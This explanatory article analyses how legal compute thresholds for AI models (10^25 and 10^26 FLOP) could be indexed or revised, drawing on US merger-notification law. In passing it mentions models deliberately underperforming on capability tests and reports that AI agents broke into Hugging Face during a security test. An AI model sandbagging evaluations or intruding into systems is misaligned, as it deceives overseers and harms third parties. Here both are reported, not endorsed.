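# Automatic indexing or official revision of AI compute thresholds

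## What a compute threshold is and why it goes out of date

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which an AI model's developer has extra duties. A developer who uses more than that amount to train a model may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such thresholds since 2024. All four laws state the amount as a fixed number, which goes out of date because developers train larger models every year and also learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Whoever drafts a threshold therefore has to decide how it will change and whether it may rise, fall or do both. A formula can adjust the number, as one does for the size of mergers that companies must report to the US government, or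 officials can revise it when they judge that the evidence justifies a change.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that computers perform while training a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. The figure 10^26 is ten times 10^25, or one order of magnitude more.

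Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, operations per second, but this measures a chip's speed, while training compute is a total number of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at their full rated speed.

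Lawmakers like this measure mainly because it is available early. A developer who knows a model's design and the amount of training data can estimate the compute before the run begins, and has good reason to when the run costs millions of dollars. A regulator can then attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model from theft. Tests of dangerous abilities can't produce scores until there is a model to test. Compute is also hard to fake. A cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design, and a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model.

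Compute thresholds are also attractive because compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Models that make fewer such errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they are misused or malfunction. Each of these relationships is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it only as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and would leave most decisions about safeguards to later tests. The EU already regulates online platforms this way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create.

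The correlation between training compute and capability has weakened somewhat since 2024. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* pointed out that developers can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability at a fraction of the compute, and that newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing after training, when they answer a question. As a result, two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This is a good argument against letting compute alone decide which models are regulated. It is a weaker argument against using compute as a filter, since regulators can tolerate some misses if they have another way to reach the models the filter lets through.

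### The thresholds in force

As of 5 December 2026, the EU and California thresholds are in force. The New York and Illinois thresholds take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still has the original figure. A general-purpose model above the threshold "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", so the Act classes it as a model with systemic risk, roughly a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the provision has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can try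 to show that a model above it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

California sets a threshold ten times higher and uses it as a plain definition. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. A model trained with less compute is outside the definition, however capable it is. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of these models.

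In California, crossing 10^26 alone triggers only the lighter duties. The developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents promptly, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Such a company must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of its risk assessments. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

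New York and Illinois copied both tests. New York's original act also had a floor of $100 million in compute cost and covered models derived from larger ones, but legislators removed both features when they aligned the act with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10^26 and $500 million figures. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers need a published framework and a yearly independent audit only from 1 January 2028. The White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws,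 so a federal law could replace all three. A bipartisan House draft would keep the 10^26 threshold.

Lawmakers also have to decide which computation counts. Developers usually train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it with smaller ones. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because in 2024 the later work typically added around 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The three state definitions instead include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, and a recital of the EU Act refers to the cumulative total. This choice matters more as developers put more compute into refinement, which can push a model over the threshold even if the pre-training run stays the same size.

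### Where the numbers came from

The figure 10^26 entered law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The order told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which developers would have to report to the government. Until the department did so, the order applied an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this a placeholder definition. No model on the market had reached 10^26 at the time, and in July 2024 Heim and Koessler still knew of none officially reported to have done so. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025.

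President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California legislators had already used its threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. They later put it into SB 53, and New York and Illinois took it from there. The threshold was meant to hold only until a department replaced it, but three states now use it to define whom they regulate.

The EU's lower threshold covered models that already existed. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was above 10^25 by outside estimates, and a handful of others had passed that figure by mid-2024. Heim and Koessler think the American and European thresholds differ tenfold because the US wanted to see models more powerful than any yet released, while the EU also wanted to cover the most powerful ones already in use.

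Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 comes from a measurement of where danger begins. The Center for Data Innovation, which worries about burdens on harmless models, finds no strong technical basis for them. Heim and Koessler, who are on the other side of the argument, concede that the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain. Updating the numbers is therefore harder than it looks, because officials have no original calculation to rerun with new data and must first decide what each number was supposed to do.

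### Why a fixed number drifts

Three trends change what a fixed threshold covers. The growth rates below come from research published in 2024 or earlier, so they illustrate how each trend works but do not measure its pace in late 2026.

The clearest trend is that training runs are getting larger. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or tenfold roughly every 20 months. That is fairly close to the 23 months between GPT-4, the first model above 10^25, and Grok 3, the first above 10^26. As runs grow, more models cross a fixed threshold each year, including models that are no longer among the most advanced. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model* that by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the EU's threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model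 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure and that it had not committed to doing so.

Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find model designs and training methods that reach a given level of capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute budget would. If that pace held, a capability that initially took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after two and a half years. Models as capable as those lawmakers had in mind can therefore fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, and they distinguish it from evasion because the developer is using better methods and has no need to hide anything.

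The amount of compute that a given sum of money buys doubled about every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning, according to 2023 research that Heim and Koessler cite. They estimated that the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at an optimistic 2024 rental price. On the same trend, it would cost about $7 million seven years later. As the price falls, smaller developers can afford to train models that reach the threshold, although the lower price doesn't make those models more dangerous.

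Cheaper chips make bigger training runs more affordable, but price-performance has improved much more slowly than training compute has grown. Price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, a gain of about 40 percent a year, while training compute quadrupled each year. Most of the difference came from developers spending more money. If investment stalled, the largest runs would grow much more slowly, but the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold would keep falling as long as chips improved.

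The $500 million revenue test protects small companies from part of this drift. A start-up that can one day afford a 10^26 run will have to publish a transparency report in California, but it will not need a full risk framework until its revenue passes that level. The test is a fixed dollar amount, though, so inflation alone will gradually bring more companies above it. The EU's presumption has no revenue test.

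These trends do not all call for the same correction: some are reasons to raise the number and others to lower it.

### Two ways to update the number

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways of keeping a threshold current. A law can set a fixed value and task regulators with changing it, as both Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act did, or it can set a rule that adjusts the value automatically. For example, the threshold could equal the compute of the largest model trained so far, or be an order of magnitude below it. If it were an order of magnitude below and the largest run grew from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would rise automatically from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25.

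Moving a threshold by rule is a form of indexing, in which a formula ties the legal number to a measured quantity and the number changes when the quantity does. The quantity could be the compute used in the largest training run, as in that example, or a price or a measure of algorithmic efficiency. In discretionary revision, officials weigh the evidence and decide whether to change the number. A single legal clause can provide for both methods. Heim and Koessler want regulators to be able to correct even an indexed threshold, because a formula written today cannot take account of what people later learn about which models are risky.

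Whether they choose automatic indexing or official revision, drafters can add a one-way ratchet, a rule that lets the threshold rise but never fall, or the reverse. For example, an indexing formula could ignore any year in which the measured quantity drops, or drafters could let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

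## Deciding what the threshold should hold constant

Whoever updates a threshold, by formula or by judgment, is trying to hold something else constant. Legislators have at least four options: they can keep the threshold close to the most advanced models, at a fixed level of dangerous capability, at a fixed training cost, or at a level that leaves a manageable number of regulated firms. In early 2024, one number could serve all four purposes. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP, a run of that size would have cost tens of millions of dollars, and only a few companies could attempt one. Since then, the four purposes have required increasingly different numbers. Unless the law names one of them, nobody can tell whether a formula is accurate or a revision is overdue.

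Proposals for new laws often skip this step. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's June 2026 regulatory proposal for describing in detail how federal law should override state law, but saying far less about how to define the thresholds or measure what they count.

### Closeness to the most advanced models

A legislature that wants to watch the frontier has to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The case for watching it is that people know least about the newest models, whereas older ones have been in use long enough for many of their faults to appear. Heim and Koessler argue that seeing the most advanced models lets a government spot problems early and get a sense of what is coming.

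Legislators who choose this target must also decide how far from the frontier to set the threshold. The American threshold of 10^26 was initially above the frontier, and the European one was at it. Heim and Koessler describe a third option, a threshold somewhat below the frontier, which in mid-2024 meant between 10^24 and 10^25. A low threshold gives a wide margin of safety, but it burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless and regulators who must check their reports. A high threshold focuses on the few models most likely to be risky and may miss other risky ones.

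The EU AI Act comes close to adopting this target. The Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which under Article 3(64) means being at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard, because drafters who meant the frontier on a particular date would have named the date. On their reading, the European Commission has to update the 10^25 figure as the frontier moves.

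The Act's updating clause, Article 51(3), makes this less clear. It directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", which fits a moving frontier. But its examples of relevant developments are algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency, and neither has much to do with how close a model is to the frontier. If better methods make every operation three times as productive for everyone, the leading developers use them to get further ahead, and a rival still needs about as much compute as the leader to match the leader's model. Efficiency matters for a threshold meant to track the frontier only when some developers have much better methods than others, which does happen and matters in the American dispute below.

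The main weakness of a frontier target is that a model doesn't become safer when a better one appears. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so after rivals release larger ones. But under a rising threshold, the next company to train an equally capable model may have no special duties. In its opening findings, *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

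### A fixed level of dangerous capability

Legislators who care about what a model can do, whatever its rank, have to lower the threshold as methods improve. Effective compute makes the arithmetic simple. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, so it measures a run by what it would have taken to get the same result with the older methods. To hold effective compute constant, officials divide the original threshold by the efficiency gain:

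new threshold = original threshold ÷ efficiency gain since the base year

If efficiency has tripled, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP becomes 3.3 × 10^25. In December 2026, Vladimir Nesov applied the same reasoning to a real model in a comment on the forum LessWrong, replying to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using the new methods could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP.

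Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency gain as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because the risk from a given level of capability can fall over time. Society may get better at withstanding attacks, AI may help defenders more than attackers, or fewer people may want to use a model to do harm. Suppose efficiency triples each year, while the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous doubles each year because defences improve. The threshold should then fall only 1.5-fold a year, from 10^26 to about 3 × 10^25 after three years. If defences improved faster than efficiency, the threshold should rise. The risk from a given level of capability can also increase, for instance if AI turns out to help attackers more than defenders.

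Better knowledge of the risks can also justify changing the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators impose duties on large models because those models *might* be dangerous. As evidence accumulates that models of a given size are harmless, a precautionary threshold should rise. This change corrects the threshold's initial level and needn't happen at a steady rate, so it is hard to write into a formula.

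A threshold meant to hold capability constant also has to allow for improvements developers make after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that these enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about an order of magnitude lower to leave room for enhancements that nobody has invented yet. This would be a one-time reduction when the law is written, in addition to the yearly reductions for better training methods.

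All of this assumes that officials can tell whether capability has stayed constant, but measuring it is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make this point in the title of their November update for the evaluation group METR, which covers abilities relevant to AI research and development. Heim and Koessler add that it is difficult to prove a model lacks an ability, and that a developer, or the model itself, may underperform on purpose.

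Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which developers have begun to publish. It measures how well a model predicts text before its later refinement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty for a legal threshold is that, because pretraining loss is measured before later refinement, the threshold would not account for anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

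### A fixed cost, or a manageable number of firms

A threshold that tracks cost has to rise as chips get cheaper. If legislators want to regulate only training runs that cost at least $70 million, and the same money buys 40 percent more compute next year, the threshold should rise by 40 percent. Tracking cost is attractive because companies that can spend that much can usually also afford to test their models and write reports.

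But cheaper chips bring more developers over the threshold without changing the risk from each model, so Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU AI Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" reflects a misunderstanding. They accept sparing those developers as a legitimate reason to raise the threshold, provided the regulator realises that society is taking on more risk in exchange.

The fourth target, a manageable number of firms, also usually raises the threshold. A regulator with enough staff to supervise ten developers could set the threshold just below the compute of the tenth-largest developer's biggest training run. If all developers' runs grew at the same rate, the threshold would rise at that rate. It would rise faster if smaller developers were catching up, and it could fall if some of the ten merged or stopped training large models.

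A limit on the number of firms keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it makes which models count as dangerous depend on the regulator's budget. If 30 companies can train a model that helps people make weapons, supervising the ten largest leaves 20 unsupervised. Some officials now want certain duties to apply regardless of how many companies there are. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced recommendations in November that include state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, and such duties would need no compute threshold if they did apply to every company.

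Algorithmic efficiency creates a conflict between this target and the previous section's. As methods improve, a dangerous capability takes less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the same improvements put that capability within reach of start-ups and university groups. A threshold low enough to catch it will impose duties on many of them and a lot of work on their regulator, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler conclude that efficiency gains may pose a regulatory dilemma. The dilemma is sharpest when the threshold is already being lowered as dangerous capabilities need less compute. If the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, better algorithms don't make those operations cheaper, and the pressure to raise it because of small developers comes mostly from cheaper chips.

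### The same threshold after three years

Thresholds designed to hold different things constant diverge quickly, as this example shows. It starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and assumes, for illustration, that each year the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold, algorithmic efficiency triples and price-performance improves 1.4-fold. The last column shows the cost of a run at the new threshold, starting from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations at 2024 prices.

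| What the law holds constant | Yearly change in the threshold | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Cost of a run at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the largest runs | multiply by 4.5 | 9.1 × 10^27 | about $2.3 billion |
| Level of capability | divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | just under $1 million |
| Cost of training | multiply by 1.4 | 2.7 × 10^26 | $70 million |
| Number of regulated firms | depends on how fast smaller developers grow | no single figure | no single figure |

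The frontier and capability thresholds now differ about 2,500-fold, although both started at 10^26 and both have worked as their drafters intended. A law that tracked the frontier would cover only companies able to spend billions of dollars on a training run, while one that held capability constant would reach a well-funded university laboratory. The cost threshold has moved least, but it would be a poor compromise between the other two because it tracks neither the newest models nor the dangerous ones.

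The frontier and capability thresholds would move apart even at slower growth rates, though by less. If the size of the largest runs and efficiency each only doubled every year, the thresholds would still be 64-fold apart after three years.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that 4.5-fold annual growth is about right for the largest runs. Starting from 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, that rate gives 9.1 × 10^26 three years later. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10^27, based on the company's overall supply of compute, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that this is roughly what the longer trend predicts. GPT-4 used somewhat more than 10^25, though, so the true rate could be a little lower, closer to the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024.

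The tripling of efficiency matches Nesov's guess for 2026 but may be too slow. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall AI progress to better algorithms, while the example's rates imply only about 42 percent. Faster efficiency gains would lower the capability threshold further and widen the gap. The price-performance rate is the oldest of the three, based on 2023 research.

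### The American dispute over 10^25

The main US argument over compute thresholds in 2026 is largely about what they should hold constant. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that on 10 June Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws without a rigorous federal law to replace them. Anthropic (2026) published a framework that month proposing duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the three state laws. Its reasoning fits a threshold meant to hold capability constant. Anthropic based the scope on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", and added that dangerous models may take less compute in future, so lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on capability.

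Anthropic combined the compute threshold with a second test. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the framework, the company writes that the rules should apply "only" to developers that also earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation and would have a government agency review all these criteria at least once a year.

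A draft federal bill from Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October, and *Politico* published it on the 16th. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). AI safety advocates thought the draft was far too weak. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it made dangerous models very hard to block and would never let the Commerce Department set safety standards.

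David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the bill covered too much. He asked "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but warned that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he later objected, on 30 November, that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller developers, to the advantage of well-funded ones.

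Sacks applies two of the other targets. The hundredfold gap is an objection only if the threshold is supposed to follow the frontier. It doesn't rebut Anthropic's claim about where danger begins, because a model 100 times smaller than the largest one can still be dangerous.

He worries about how many start-ups would be regulated, and he has a point about the compute figure. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $7 million in 2024, and on the price trend above it would cost less than $4 million now. Plenty of start-ups can raise that. But under the June framework, a start-up with little revenue would be exempt no matter how much compute it used, unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development. If the bill keeps those tests, it could "eventually" reach much of Silicon Valley only as more companies earn or spend enough on AI to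 meet them. That could well happen, because AI revenue can grow much faster than inflation, but those companies would no longer be small.

On 4 December Anthropic released figures that complicate Sacks's comparison. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. They include models that pushed the frontier of AI capability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports McCandlish's explanation that many recent gains came from better algorithms, so compute tracks the capability frontier less closely than people expected. According to backslashN, the figures cover the later stages of training as well as the first, and the state laws count those stages too.

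McCandlish's statement is consistent with Sacks's figure of 10^27, since "most" leaves room for larger models, and Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable probably exceeded 10^26. But the statement does show that "the frontier" can mean either the largest models or the most capable ones. The largest may well be near 10^27, while some models that were among the most capable when they came out took less than a tenth of that. A threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest run, at 10^26, would miss these smaller models, as California's does now. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is more likely to catch them. This is a problem for reading Article 3(64) as a reason to raise the EU threshold, because the article defines the frontier by capability, and a higher compute figure could exclude models that meet the definition.

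McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and says that it left the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. OpenAI's agents carried out that break-in during a security test. McCandlish wants policy to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law. It now believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals and that a threshold of 10^25 would therefore affect it more than most other developers. That only partly weakens the suspicion that Anthropic chose the number to burden competitors, because Sacks's complaint is about the cost of compliance relative to a company's resources. A rich company can comply more easily than a poorer one, even if more of its models are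 regulated.

The disclosure strengthens the case that 10^26 is too high for a law aimed at capability, but it is weaker evidence that 10^25 is right. McCandlish did not say how far below 10^26 the smaller models were, and nobody has shown that dangerous abilities begin at 10^25. Even if 10^25 were right today, the correct figure would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 if efficiency tripled over the next year.

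Anthropic's framework suggests that drafters can handle two conflicting targets by giving each its own number. The compute figure can fall as models need less compute to reach a given capability, while the revenue and spending tests keep small companies out. Each number can also have its own updating rule, as the revenue test already does with its inflation adjustment. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model stays exempt. California accepted the same drawback with its $500 million revenue test, though only for its strictest duties. If a single compute figure serves both purposes, every improvement in algorithms is a reason to lower it to keep covering the same capability, but also a reason to raise it to keep small companies out.

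## What merger-notification thresholds show about indexing

A formula has adjusted the main notification threshold in US merger law every year since 2005. Before that, the threshold stayed at its 1976 level until Congress raised it in a single step in 2001, so its history includes periods with and without a formula.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before they close a large merger or acquisition. They must then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies suspect a threat to competition, they can demand more documents in a "second request", which lengthens the wait, and they can ask a court to stop the deal. According to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025, before 1976 companies often completed troubling mergers before the agencies could study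 them, and courts often would not undo the deals.

The size threshold is a first filter, as Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to be. Antitrust law applies even to small mergers that companies don't have to report. Of the 18 deals that the agencies acted against in fiscal year 2025, two had not gone through the notification system. If a merger threshold is badly set, the agencies therefore lose early warning but can still act. California's law gives no such power over models below its compute threshold, because they fall outside the law's definition altogether.

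### A fixed threshold, then a sudden rise

The original Act covered a deal that left the buyer with more than $15 million of the other company's shares and assets, or with at least 15 percent of them. One party also had to have at least $100 million in sales or assets, and the other at least $10 million. The old wording, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, has no mechanism for adjusting these amounts.

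Gross national product (GNP) is the value of everything that a country's residents and companies produce in a year, at home or abroad. Before adjusting for inflation, American GNP was about 5.4 times as large in 2000 as in 1976, according to the quarterly figures in the Federal Reserve Board's *Gross National Product (GNP); Total, Transactions* (2026). A merger threshold that kept pace would have reached about $82 million. The actual threshold was still $15 million, so the smallest deals it covered were less than a fifth as large, relative to the economy, as in 1976.

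Companies reported 1,589 transactions in fiscal year 1992 and a record 4,926 in fiscal year 2000, according to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress* (2001). The fixed threshold explains only part of this increase. GNP grew by about 57 percent over those eight years while filings tripled, and the agencies' report for fiscal year 1998 described "a merger wave of unprecedented proportions".

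In December 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, effective 1 February 2001, and dropped the 15 percent test. Filings fell to 2,376 in fiscal year 2001 and to 1,187 the year after. The old rules still applied for the first four months of fiscal year 2001. The FTC and Department of Justice (2002) attributed the initial drop largely to the new law. The end of the merger boom must have contributed, because the total value of reported deals also fell, from about $3 trillion to about $1 trillion.

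Second requests fell from 98 to 70 in fiscal year 2001, a much smaller drop than in filings. This is some evidence that the higher threshold mostly removed deals that the agencies would have cleared without further investigation anyway. If so, the agencies and the companies had spent years on paperwork of little use because nobody had updated the threshold.

### The formula

The legislation of 2000 also told the FTC to adjust the threshold each year from fiscal year 2005. It borrowed a formula from an older provision of the U.S. Code, which stops one person from serving as a director of two competing corporations. Under that provision, the amounts are "increased (or decreased)" in line with GNP, "as determined by the Department of Commerce or its successor". For the merger threshold, the base is GNP in the year to 30 September 2003:

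new threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in the year to 30 September 2003)

According to Federal Reserve figures, GNP was $11.33 trillion in the base year and $30.37 trillion in the year to September 2025. That ratio of 2.680 gives a threshold of $134.0 million. The official figure in the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) is $133.9 million. The Federal Reserve updated its table two months after the FTC did its calculation, so revisions to GNP probably explain the difference.

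The FTC must publish the new amounts by 31 January, and they take effect 30 days after publication. In 2026 it published them on 16 January, and they took effect on 17 February. Congress originally set the deadline for the older provision at 30 October, one month after the fiscal year ends, but moved it to 31 January in 1993. The drafter of any indexing rule has to leave enough time to measure the quantity the rule uses.

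This process requires no one to make a decision. When the FTC wrote the formula into its rules in *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005), it treated the changes as "technical and non-substantive" and did not consult the public. The FTC can exempt types of deal that are unlikely to break antitrust law, but the statute does not let it replace the formula's figure. Canada also indexes its merger threshold but lets officials override the result. Companies can work out the American figure before the FTC announces it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross National Product (GNP)* (2026), updated on 25 November, implies a threshold of about $142 million for 2027.

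Congress chose $50 million in 2000 but measured GNP growth from 2003, so the formula permanently leaves out the roughly 12 percent by which GNP grew in between. If the base were fiscal year 2000, the threshold would now be about $150 million. The same oversight would be far more serious in a compute law. If the law is meant to track the largest training runs and those grow 4.5-fold a year, a three-year gap between choosing the number and starting the index would leave the threshold 91 times too low.

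The FTC also chose to index the $1 billion limit in its rule on large minority stakes, though the statute did not require it to. It did so to keep an indexed $500 million threshold from catching up with the limit. That threshold has since risen to $1.339 billion, so it would have passed a fixed limit. An AI law with a general compute threshold and a lower one for biological models, as Executive Order 14110 had, would likewise need to consider the gap between the two when adjusting either one.

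Under another FTC rule, a company that has filed for a deal has one year to reach the threshold that applied when it filed, even if the FTC adjusts the threshold in the meantime. Large training runs take months, so a compute law with a moving threshold needs a similar rule for runs that are underway when the threshold changes.

Even the rounding can cause confusion. Under the 2005 rule, adjusted amounts round up to the next $100,000. But in 2025 the FTC adjusted the $200 million threshold to $505.8 million and the $50 million threshold to $126.4 million, when rounding up would have made the second figure $126.5 million. The agency seems to round to the nearest $100,000 instead. The difference is trivial in size, but it matters to companies near a threshold.

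### Two falls in 22 adjustments

The formula can lower the threshold as well as raise it. GNP fell by about 2.4 percent in fiscal year 2009, and the threshold fell from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in February 2010. Cleary Gottlieb's *FTC Announces Lower Hart-Scott-Rodino Notification Thresholds Effective as of February 22, 2010* (2010) noted that this was the first decrease. The second decrease, from $94 million to $92 million, came in March 2021. WilmerHale's *HSR Size of Transaction Threshold to Decrease to $92 Million* (2021) attributed it to the drop in GNP in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

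The FTC seems to have lowered the threshold in 2021 because of early GNP estimates that statisticians later revised. On the figures now available, GNP in fiscal year 2020 was almost exactly the same as the year before. The mistake did little harm, because it was about 2 percent and didn't carry over to later years. Each year's calculation starts from the base year, not from the previous threshold.

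Congress indexed merger filing fees differently from the notification thresholds, which can move up or down. Since 2023 the fees have followed the Consumer Price Index, but only by its "percentage increase, if any", so they can rise but not fall.

### Filings under the indexed threshold

The agencies' annual reports give the number of transactions for each fiscal year, and these are some of the most telling:

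| Fiscal year | Main threshold | Transactions reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $15 million | 1,589 |
| 2000 | $15 million | 4,926 |
| 2002 | $50 million | 1,187 |
| 2005 | $50 million, then $53.1 million | 1,675 |
| 2009 | $65.2 million for most of the year | 716 |
| 2021 | $94 million, then $92 million | 3,520 |
| 2025 | $126.4 million for most of the year | 2,006 |

Between fiscal years 2005 and 2025, GNP grew 2.35-fold in current dollars, while filings rose by about 20 percent. This is roughly the result one would want from an index meant to keep the law's scope steady. In 2005 the FTC estimated that a typical annual increase in the threshold would exempt about 45 transactions from filing, or around 4 percent of the total, but the effect accumulates over 20 such increases.

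The index has not smoothed the yearly workload, however. Filings fell by 59 percent in fiscal year 2009, according to the FTC and Department of Justice, and more than doubled in 2021. Changes of 2 or 3 percent in the threshold can't account for swings of that size, which came from slumps and booms in mergers. A legislature that wants to give an AI regulator a manageable number of firms to oversee shouldn't expect this kind of index to do it.

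### A bank regulator's alternative

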